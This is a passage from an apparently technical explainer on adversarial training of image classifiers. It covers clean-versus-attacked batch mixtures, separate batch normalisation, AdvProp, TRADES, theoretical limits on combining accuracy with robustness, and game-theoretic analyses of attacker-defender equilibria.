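Including four adversarial images in each batch more than doubled accuracy under attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 barely improved accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points, so the group chose 16.

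These ratios are a poor guide for training against a stronger attacker. A network can learn to resist a one-step attack without becoming robust, which may be why so few examples were enough. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but the network didn't become robust to them and still lost a significant amount of clean accuracy. They thought much larger networks might be necessary.

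### Why clean images can reduce robustness

The best ratio was very different against a strong attack. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet using PGD with 30 steps and a budget of 16, then tested it with 2,000 steps. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when they trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and rose to 39.2% when they removed the clean images. Removing only some of the clean images also helped.

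Their attack pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong label out of 999. This is easier to withstand than an attack that can settle for any wrong label, so 39.2% overstates robustness to the stronger attack. The comparison between the two mixtures is still fair, since both faced the same attack.

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalization for the surprisingly large damage done by extra correctly labelled images. During training, a batch-normalization layer subtracts each channel's mean over the batch from the values in that channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, the layer uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

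Xie and Yuille found that attacked images produced values inside the network with larger means and variances than clean images did, even though both passed through the same filters. Suppose that in one channel the clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacked values have mean 2 and variance 4. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and variance 3.5. After normalization, the clean values have a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.53, and the attacked values have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.07. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the normalization layer is supposed to produce.

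To fix this, they gave the network two sets of batch-normalization layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, so that each set computes its statistics from one kind of image. All other layers were shared. With the adversarial set switched on, the network trained on the equal mixture reached 38.3% robust accuracy, less than a point below the network trained without clean images. With the clean set switched on, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

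Kurakin and colleagues had given seemingly opposite advice, that each batch should contain both clean and attacked images. That is probably sensible when the network has only one set of batch normalization layers. If batches alternated between clean and attacked images, the statistics would jump back and forth during training, and the running averages used at test time would match neither kind.

The two good results come from different sets of layers, so they don't describe a single working classifier. Someone has to choose a set before the network can classify an image, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nothing at test time shows whether an image is clean. A detector could choose, but the attacker could then try to fool the detector as well.

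The explanation is also in some doubt. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes networks that kept a single set of batch statistics but learned separate scales and offsets for clean and attacked images, and these networks achieved high clean and robust accuracy too. Separate parameters also worked with types of normalization that treat each image on its own and so have no batch statistics to mix. Clean and attacked images do have different statistics, but the main benefit may come from giving the network a few parameters to adapt to each kind of image.

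### Choosing a recipe for clean accuracy or for robustness

Someone who only wants better clean accuracy can avoid the choice at test time by discarding the adversarial layers after training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) call this method AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. For each clean batch, they use the adversarial layers to generate attacked examples. They then compute the clean loss with the clean layers and the attacked loss with the adversarial layers, and update the network on the sum.

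| Network | Clean images only | Ordinary mixture | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

*Clean accuracy on ImageNet, with a training budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.*

The separate layers made a large difference for the ResNets but hardly any for EfficientNet-B7, which also improved with the ordinary mixture. Xie and colleagues think that a strong enough network can represent both kinds of image without separate layers. They also used a budget of 4, whereas earlier ImageNet studies used 16, so their attacked images stayed closer to the clean ones.

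AdvProp helped EfficientNet-B7 more on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers often mislabel them. Accuracy there was 37.7% after clean training, 40.4% with the ordinary mixture and 44.7% with AdvProp. AdvProp shouldn't be counted as a defence, because none of these tests involves an attacker and the method discards the layers that made Xie and Yuille's networks robust.

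The best attack for this purpose is also different. The smallest network in the family, EfficientNet-B0, reached 77.6% clean accuracy with a one-step attack and a budget of 1, but only 77.1% with five steps and a budget of 4. Large networks did slightly better with the stronger attack. Removing the limit on the perturbation didn't reduce accuracy, and EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.3% when trained with an unprojected version of PGD. An attack used as data augmentation only needs to produce useful training images, so it doesn't need the precise perturbation set that a security guarantee requires.

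A defender who wants robustness can keep the adversarial layers instead. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) sends clean images through auxiliary layers during training, discards those layers afterwards, and uses the adversarial layers for every test image. This needs no detector, but clean test images then pass through layers whose statistics come from attacked images. In AdvProp networks, using the adversarial layers for clean images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points for EfficientNet-B7.

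### Training on one kind and then the other

Training can also use attacked and clean images in separate stages. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNets on attacked images for 175 epochs and then fine-tuned them on clean images, continuing from the parameters already learned. EfficientNet-B3 reached 78.2% clean accuracy when trained on attacked images throughout, 81.5% with the clean fine-tuning, and 81.7% when trained only on clean images. With the fine-tuning, EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher than with clean training alone. The last stage doesn't penalize a loss of robustness, so this order makes sense only when the goal is clean accuracy.

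To make a classifier robust, training should end with the adversarial images. A defender can fine-tune an existing classifier on them, which takes much less compute than training with a many-step attack from the beginning.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, did this with a small network at CERN. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber, and the crystals work only at a precise angle. As a crystal rotates, the network reads signals from two radiation monitors and helps operators find that angle. To account for sensor noise and beam fluctuations, the perturbation set includes changes shared by both monitors and separate noise in each.

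Starting from the clean-trained network, they fine-tuned it on PGD examples generated during training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

*The last three columns give the share of test signals for which PGD failed to change the prediction.*

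The test set has 296 signals, so the gain of 0.4 points on clean data is one more correct answer. This doesn't show that fine-tuning improves clean accuracy, though it does suggest that any loss was small. The gain at the largest budget is about 55 signals, which is much less likely to be due to chance. The robustness figures also count predictions that were wrong before the attack if the attack can't change them, so they aren't quite the usual robust accuracy.

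Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked signals served as useful extra data because the dataset has only 1,689 examples. This fits Kurakin's explanation of why MNIST networks gained clean accuracy and ImageNet networks lost it. Fink and colleagues also report that fine-tuning beat full adversarial training on both measures, but their experimental evaluation did not include that comparison.

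### TRADES

All of these recipes compare the classifier's answer on an attacked image with the correct label. TRADES compares it with the classifier's own answer on the clean image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. If a classifier gets 10% of clean inputs wrong, and another 35% are classified correctly but are within ε of the boundary, its robust error is 45%.

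Neither part has a useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss. With f(x) for the classifier's probabilities on x, the objective is

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

L is the ordinary loss on the clean image, D measures how far the attack moves the prediction, and β sets the weight of D. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where later papers write β. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the list of predicted probabilities for the clean image and q is the list for the attacked image. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical.

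Suppose there are two labels, and a confident classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image but 0.6 under the worst attack. A cautious classifier gives it 0.6 in both cases. Both have a loss of 0.511 under attack, so they are equally good under the ordinary min-max objective. The cautious classifier's TRADES loss is also 0.511 for any β, because its prediction doesn't change under attack. The confident classifier has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, so its TRADES loss is 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 6. TRADES therefore favours the confident classifier at β = 1 and the cautious one at β = 6.

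At the clean image, D is at its minimum of zero and has no slope, so PGD would have no direction to follow. The training loop therefore adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image before running PGD.

The second term doesn't use the correct label, so defenders can compute it on unlabelled images. But if the classifier gets a clean image wrong, the second term still pushes it to give that wrong answer throughout the ball, and only the first term pushes it towards the right one.

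Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. The budget was 0.031, and they tested with 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. In the last step, from 4 to 5, the loss is three times the gain. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

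They also compared TRADES with earlier recipes on CIFAR-10, this time with much wider networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues' method | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| Attacked images only (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than Mądry's method, which trains on attacked images alone, so some of that method's loss of accuracy was avoidable. With β = 6, TRADES had nearly ten points more robust accuracy than Mądry's method and 2.4 points less clean accuracy. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.4%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, which tested defences against attackers who could see only the predicted labels.

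Penalising changes in the output doesn't always work this well. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, keeps Goodfellow's mixture and adds a penalty on the distance between the network's raw outputs for the clean and attacked images. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet tests, it raised robust accuracy from 20.9% to 23.0% with shared normalisation layers, but lowered it from 38.3% to 35.3% with separate ones.

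### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Better training can recover some clean accuracy, but on some data no method can achieve both high accuracy and high robustness. Tsipras and colleagues gave the standard example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability, say, 0.9 and −y otherwise. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) uses this value in its account of the example. The input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

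Together, the weak features are far more reliable than the strong one, which is right only 90% of the time. If d is 10,000, their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker moves each weak feature 0.06 towards the wrong label, which changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average now points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 90% accuracy under the attack.

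No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, the weak features of an input labelled +1 look exactly like those of a clean input labelled −1. If the strong feature is +1, the attacked input looks like a clean −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 10% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on at most a tenth of them, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. Under attack, following them gives the wrong label, so robust accuracy can't exceed 9%.

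Experimental results are consistent with this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks relied only on a few input features that correlated strongly with the label, while ordinary networks also used very weakly correlated ones. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated features and then gradually added the rest, clean accuracy eventually rose while robustness fell.

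*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the set-up somewhat misleading, because the weak features are nearly perfect on their own. In its experiments, classifiers that used only non-robust features had lower clean accuracy than those that also used robust ones. In its own version of the example, both kinds of feature are imperfect, but accuracy and robustness still conflict.

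Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that matches these labels makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, because the next interval is always within reach. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error. However, the attacker in this example can change the true class of every input, so one could attribute the errors to the attack budget rather than the classifier.

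### Classes that are far enough apart

Real classes may not overlap or crowd together as they do in these examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are far enough apart, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

With two classes, the idea is simple. Suppose that every positive input is at least 2r from every negative one. Define

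f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative input − distance from x to the nearest positive input) / 2r,

and predict "positive" when f is above zero. At any positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f falls by less than 1 and stays above zero. The same argument works for negative inputs. The proof depends on f being locally smooth, in the sense that it can't change faster than a fixed rate near the data.

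This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose weak features come from overlapping normal distributions that leave no gap between the classes. It isn't settled which case real photographs resemble. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* includes neural networks that are both highly accurate and highly robust on some image datasets, but these only show that such networks exist. The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every input that could occur, and a network trained on a finite sample may not come close to matching that classifier.

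### More data

Even if a good classifier exists, the defender may have too few examples to find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training for this case. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and uses it to label a larger set of unlabelled inputs. They then train a robust classifier on both sets.

In the version based on TRADES, the new classifier is trained to match the ordinary classifier's answers on the extra clean inputs and to keep those answers when the inputs are attacked. It can then learn the ordinary classifier's accurate behaviour at many more points, so robust training is less likely to disturb its predictions between the labelled examples. The extra inputs can be synthetic.

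More data helps only if a shortage of data causes the loss. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the 9% limit applies even to a defender who knows the distribution exactly.

### More flexible classifiers

Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of the classifier. For one classification problem, he showed that linear classifiers must satisfy

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ, so a linear classifier with almost no clean errors fails on almost every attacked input. A more complicated classifier might avoid this.

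In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied the opposite extreme, where the defender may divide the input space into two classes in any way. They compared the classifier that minimizes error under attack with the Bayes classifier, which minimizes error on clean data. They measured geometric accuracy by how far apart the two classifiers' regions are, which is roughly the greatest distance from a point that one classifier labels positive to the nearest point that the other labels positive.

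They proved that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. That bound is almost uninformative when d is large. For ε = 0.01 and d = 100, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.96, compared with 0.1 for √ε and 0.01 for ε.

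The new theorem assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the Bayes boundary, which is the most accurate decision boundary. Under these conditions, a robust classifier's boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary and converges to it as the budget shrinks to zero.

A small distance between boundaries can still mean a large loss of clean accuracy. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, moving every weak feature by 0.06 carries nearly all the data across the most accurate boundary, so two classifiers can be only 0.06 apart in ℓ∞ and disagree on almost every input. Morris and colleagues describe that example as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument for the 9% limit applies to every classifier, so a more flexible classifier can't remove the conflict in that example.

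The theorem is also of little use at the scale of image classification. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The finite-data version needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. At the usual budget of ε = 8/255, even C = 1.5 would require more than 10^6,900 training images.

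## Why adversarial training is called a zero-sum game

In game theory, a game is defined by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs they receive once everyone has chosen. In adversarial training, the defender's strategy is a choice of parameters θ, and the attacker's strategy is a rule that assigns each example a perturbation from the perturbation set. The attacker's payoff is the average loss on the perturbed examples, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that loss. If the loss is 1.4, the attacker's payoff is 1.4 and the defender's is −1.4. The game is called zero-sum because the two payoffs always add up to zero.

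Many defenders also minimize a penalty for large weights or a loss on clean images. The game stays zero-sum if the attacker maximizes the same total, and the added terms don't affect which attack is best because no perturbation changes them. The game is no longer zero-sum when the attacker has a goal other than maximizing the defender's loss, such as causing one particular wrong label.

### Who moves first

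The min-max formula also sets an order of play. The defender commits to θ, and the attacker sees θ and then chooses the worst perturbation for each example. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, with the defender as leader. The defender's best choice is the min-max solution, the θ that gives the smallest loss after the attacker's best reply. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, argue that this order makes sense because a classifier's parameters are often public and the attacker exploits them. A deployed classifier also uses the same parameters for every input, while the attacker can compute a new perturbation for each one.

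In the reverse order, the attacker commits to a perturbation for every example, and the defender then fits the best parameters to the perturbed examples. The attacker's best choice is now the max-min solution. Hamm and Mehra consider this order not very realistic, but it gives a lower bound on the loss. Neither player can be worse off for moving second, since they can always ignore what they have seen, so

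max-min loss ≤ min-max loss.

A Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone, involves no order at all. In a zero-sum game, strategies θ* and δ* form an equilibrium if

L(θ*, δ) ≤ L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*)

for every allowed δ and every θ, where L is the average loss and δ stands for the attacker's whole rule. Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point, because the loss is at its highest in the attacker's direction and at its lowest in the defender's. In a zero-sum game, Nash equilibria and saddle points are therefore the same thing.

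A saddle point (θ*, δ*) exists only if the max-min and min-max losses are equal. At that point, the attacker can't raise the loss above L(θ*, δ*) and the defender can't lower it, even if each sees the other's choice. A min-max solution doesn't require this equality, so a defender can have a best classifier against an attacker who sees its parameters even when the game has no equilibrium.

### Two classifiers and two attacks

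Suppose the defender has only two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker can push an input either right or left. A mislabels the input only if the attacker pushes it right, and B only if the attacker pushes it left. With the zero-one loss, the attacker gains 1 if the classifier mislabels the input and 0 otherwise.

| | Push right | Push left |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

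If the defender commits to a classifier first, the attacker picks the push that defeats it, so the min-max loss is 1. If the attacker commits to a push first, the defender picks the classifier that withstands it, so the max-min loss is 0. No cell of the table is an equilibrium. When A faces a push to the right, the defender prefers to switch to B. The attacker then prefers to push left, and the defender switches back to A.

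Both players can also choose at random. If the defender uses A with probability p, a push to the right succeeds with probability p and a push to the left with probability 1 − p. An attacker who knows p picks the better of the two, so the defender minimizes the attacker's gain by setting p to 1/2. By the same reasoning, an attacker who must commit first does best by pushing each way half the time. The expected loss is 1/2 in both orders of play, so these two random choices form an equilibrium. Game theorists call a random choice a mixed strategy and a fixed choice a pure strategy.

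The defender has halved the loss without finding a better classifier, purely because the attacker doesn't know whether A or B will receive the input. The loss stays at 1/2 even if the attacker knows how both classifiers work and that each has a probability of 1/2, but it returns to 1 if the attacker sees the random draw before choosing a push. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If the system draws a new classifier for every submission, an attacker who pushes right five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

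This game is part of a slightly larger example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021). Inputs lie on a line, and the attacker can move each by at most 1. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. The rest have the label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. Classifier A predicts +1 only above 1/2, and B predicts +1 only below −1/2. Each misclassifies 25% of clean inputs and all attacked ones. Choosing between A and B at random with equal probability lowers the error under attack to 75%. On average, this classifies half of the inputs at 0 correctly but none of the others, because the attacker moves those to 0, where A and B both predict −1. Random choice helps only on inputs where no single perturbation fools both classifiers.

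This improvement depends on the defender having only A and B. A classifier that always predicts −1 is right about every input labelled −1, whatever the attacker does. Its error under attack is 50%, so this fixed classifier beats the mixture.

### Averaging instead of drawing

Drawing a classifier at random is different from averaging the classifiers' outputs, and which is better depends on the loss. Suppose each push fools either A or B but not both, and each classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it isn't fooled and 0.1 when it is. A random draw then has an average cross-entropy loss of (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.20. A single classifier that averages the two probabilities gives the correct label 0.5 under either push, for a loss of 0.69, so it is better for the defender under cross-entropy. Under the zero-one loss, the random draw is better because it is right half the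 time, while the averaged classifier always produces a tie, which Meunier and colleagues count as an error.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so the loss of an average prediction is never above the average of the losses. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) use convexity to prove that min-max and max-min are equal even when the defender doesn't randomise. Their result requires a convex loss and a convex set of classifiers, meaning a set that contains the average of any two of its members. The attacker must also be free to use any rule within the budget, including a random one.

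The set of all possible classifiers is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers on fixed features. Neural networks of one fixed design don't form a convex set, because reproducing the average of two networks usually takes a larger one. Bose and colleagues call such networks "almost convex" and suggest that they can approximate the equilibrium, but don't prove it. Meunier and colleagues object that an equilibrium under a convex loss may have little to do with the error rate, because other researchers have proved that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the zero-one loss in the adversarial setting.

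### What random choice guarantees

Meunier and colleagues proved a result that covers the zero-one loss directly. The defender chooses a probability distribution over parameters, and the attacker may divide each example among several points in its ball. The loss must be bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that its value at any jump is the higher one. The zero-one loss meets these conditions if ties count as errors and the classifier's output changes continuously with the input. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so it meets them only if the probabilities stay bounded away from zero.

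Under these conditions, the min-max and max-min losses are equal. An attacker who knows the defender's probabilities, but not the result of the random draw, therefore cannot force a higher loss than an attacker who must commit in advance.

The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender can get as close as they like to the optimal loss but may not be able to reach it exactly, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium. The theorem guarantees an exact equilibrium if the set of parameters is compact and the loss doesn't jump upwards at a point as θ varies. The zero-one loss generally violates the second condition. With a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

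Only a player who moves first may need randomness, because once the defender has announced their probabilities, some fixed perturbation of each input is as good for the attacker as any random one. The theorem doesn't imply that a mixture must beat the best fixed classifier. According to Meunier and colleagues, an optimal fixed classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. In 2021, the exact conditions under which a defender needs randomness were still an open problem in their view.

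### Equilibria without randomness

For linear classifiers, the game can sometimes have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Bose and colleagues show this for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack. The defender uses the weights w* that minimise the worst-case loss, and the attacker shifts each input by the FGSM perturbation for w*. This pair is an equilibrium if none of the weights in w* is zero. The attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so it stays the worst one for any classifier whose weights have the same signs. Near w*, the loss on the shifted inputs therefore equals the worst-case loss, which w* minimises, so the defender can't gain from a small change in the weights. A large change doesn't help either, because the loss on the shifted inputs is convex in the weights.

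Such an attacker loses nothing by committing first. Bose and colleagues studied attackers who cannot query the target classifier and know only its type. They trained a network to generate perturbations against a classifier that was learning to resist them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generated attacks improved on earlier methods by a relative 29.9% on average against undefended networks and 47.2% against robust ones.

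Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found an equilibrium in a game where the classifier stays fixed and both players add a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε to the input at the same time. The attacker gets 1 if the predicted label changes and −1 if it doesn't. The defender doesn't know the original input, so they have to add the same vector to every input, though they may draw that vector at random.

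The attacker's equilibrium strategy is the fast gradient method, the ℓ2 version of FGSM, which moves each input straight towards the decision boundary. The defender finds the vectors that would make the largest share of inputs safe from every attack, and picks one of them at random. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, but it differs from the usual defence of that name, which adds Gaussian noise without regard to the classifier. The randomness isn't essential, because any of the best vectors works equally well.

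The defence can work because some inputs are farther from the boundary than the attacker can move them. If ε is 1, an attacker can push a positive input across the boundary when it is only 0.5 away. If all the negative inputs are at least 2 from the boundary, moving every input 0.75 in the positive direction makes that input and all the negative ones safe, because each is then at least 1.25 away. When inputs of both classes are close to the boundary, a shift that protects one class exposes the other.

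Pal and Vidal's proof assumes that the boundary is flat within 2ε of every input. The attacker's best direction is then the same whatever the defender adds, so the order of moves makes no difference. They tested the defence on pairs of MNIST classes, using a version of the network with its boundary straightened to fit this assumption. The defence raised average accuracy under the fast gradient attack from 53.3% to 71.2%, but this doesn't measure how well it protects the original network.

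### An attacker who pays for each perturbation

A small penalty on the attacker can remove an equilibrium in fixed strategies. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) starts with two classes that follow bell curves on either side of a boundary at 0. Without a penalty, the attacker moves every input towards the boundary by the full budget. Both curves move inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary is still at 0 and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

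Pinot and colleagues then subtract a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, from the attacker's objective for each input moved. (A second version bases the penalty on the distance moved.) The attacker now moves only inputs that can cross the boundary, sending positive inputs within ε of it to the negative side and negative inputs within ε of it to the positive side. The strip on each side of the boundary then contains only inputs from the other class, so the defender's best reply is to swap the labels in both strips. The attack then no longer works, and the attacker wants a different one. They prove that such a game never has an equilibrium in pure strategies, however small the penalty, if inputs of both classes can occur anywhere.

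They also prove that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier in this game. The defender takes a classifier h₁, finds the best attack on it, and then finds the best reply h₂ to that attack. The defender then uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α, where α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.3 and α is 0.8. An attack that fools only h₁ gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, down from 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the defender used h₁ alone. An attack that fools only h₂ gains 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker doesn't make it.

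The argument relies on the penalty. An attacker who faces no penalty for perturbing inputs would also attack those that only h₂ gets wrong, and the mixture might then be no better than h₁. Adversarial training normally uses such an attacker, since PGD perturbs every image whether or not the label can change. Pinot and colleagues conclude from the lack of an equilibrium that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. That conclusion holds for their penalised game but doesn't necessarily apply to the usual objective.

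### Does training find an equilibrium?

Even when an equilibrium exists, two players who take turns choosing their best response may never reach it. In the game with classifiers A and B, they would cycle through the four cells forever.

Hamm and Mehra produced something similar on MNIST. They attacked a network with FGSM, retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, and repeated this for 80 rounds. They also trained two networks in the ordinary way, with a new attack before each small update. One of these had a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

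| Network | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | Attack from round 80 | New FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| After round 1 | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| After round 2 | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| After round 80 | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |
| New attack before each update | 15.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with gradient penalty | 8.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |

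*Error rates with a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, equal to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale.*

The second retraining fixed the network's weakness to the latest attack but brought back its weakness to the first. After 80 rounds, the network resisted all of these attacks much better, though a new one still fooled it 13.1% of the time. Ordinary training with small updates reduced that rate to 2.6%.

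The gradient penalty corrects for the attacker's next move, which the ordinary update leaves out. This correction would be unnecessary under Danskin's theorem if the attack always found the exact maximum, but a single gradient step usually falls short of it. At this budget, the penalty lowered the worst error in the row from 15.7% to 8.5%. It also helped at two of the other three budgets, but made the results slightly worse at the third.

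Training had prepared these networks only for a one-step attacker, and none of them had reached a min-max solution over the full perturbation set. Hamm and Mehra trained a second neural network to generate perturbations of the same maximum size. It fooled the round-80 network on every test image and the network with the gradient penalty on 95.6% of them.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that having the attacker and defender take turns optimizing can fail even for a linear classifier. In their game, each feature has mean μ for inputs labelled +1 and −μ for inputs labelled −1, and the features are independent given the label. The defender minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on squared weights. A feature is non-robust if the attacker's budget ε is at least |μ|.

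If a feature has a mean of μ = 0.01 and a positive weight, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 subtracts 0.02 from the feature in every input labelled +1, which changes the mean to −0.01. The defender's best reply is then a weight that is zero or negative. If it is negative, the attacker adds 0.02 instead, the mean becomes 0.03, and the weight goes back to zero or above. Balcan and colleagues show that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, the weight penalty is large enough, the budget is more than twice each non-robust mean, and the variances are bounded.

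The same game has an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, half of the budget, so that its mean is zero for both labels. The defender has no reason to give the feature weight. When the weight is zero, every perturbation of that feature produces the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier is the same in every equilibrium of the game and ignores all non-robust features.

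This is also why Bose's result for logistic regression excludes zero weights. When a weight is zero, the attacker can't tell from its sign how far to shift the feature, and only the right shift will keep the defender from using that feature.

To test the theory, Balcan and colleagues generated data with about 2,000 weak features like this one and a strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Training in which the classifier and attacker took turns produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the loss and minimised it, which produced a classifier with 70% accuracy on both measures, as expected if it relied on the strong feature.

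A second comparison used a linear classifier that told MNIST 0s from 1s at a budget of 64/255. After ten rounds of five gradient steps each, direct minimisation reached about 80% robust accuracy and taking turns reached about 20%. But the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took only one gradient step per round. The turn-taking method's robust accuracy fell by about ten points when the defender took two steps per round, and by almost twenty when it took three.

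Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result that Balcan and colleagues found surprising, because taking one step against each new attack is almost the same as minimising the worst-case loss directly. The usual training loop works this way, so the failure to converge mainly concerns defenders who fully refit the classifier to each batch of attacks. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss is convex, and small enough steps will get close to its minimum. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and Bose and colleagues described convergence for them as an open question.

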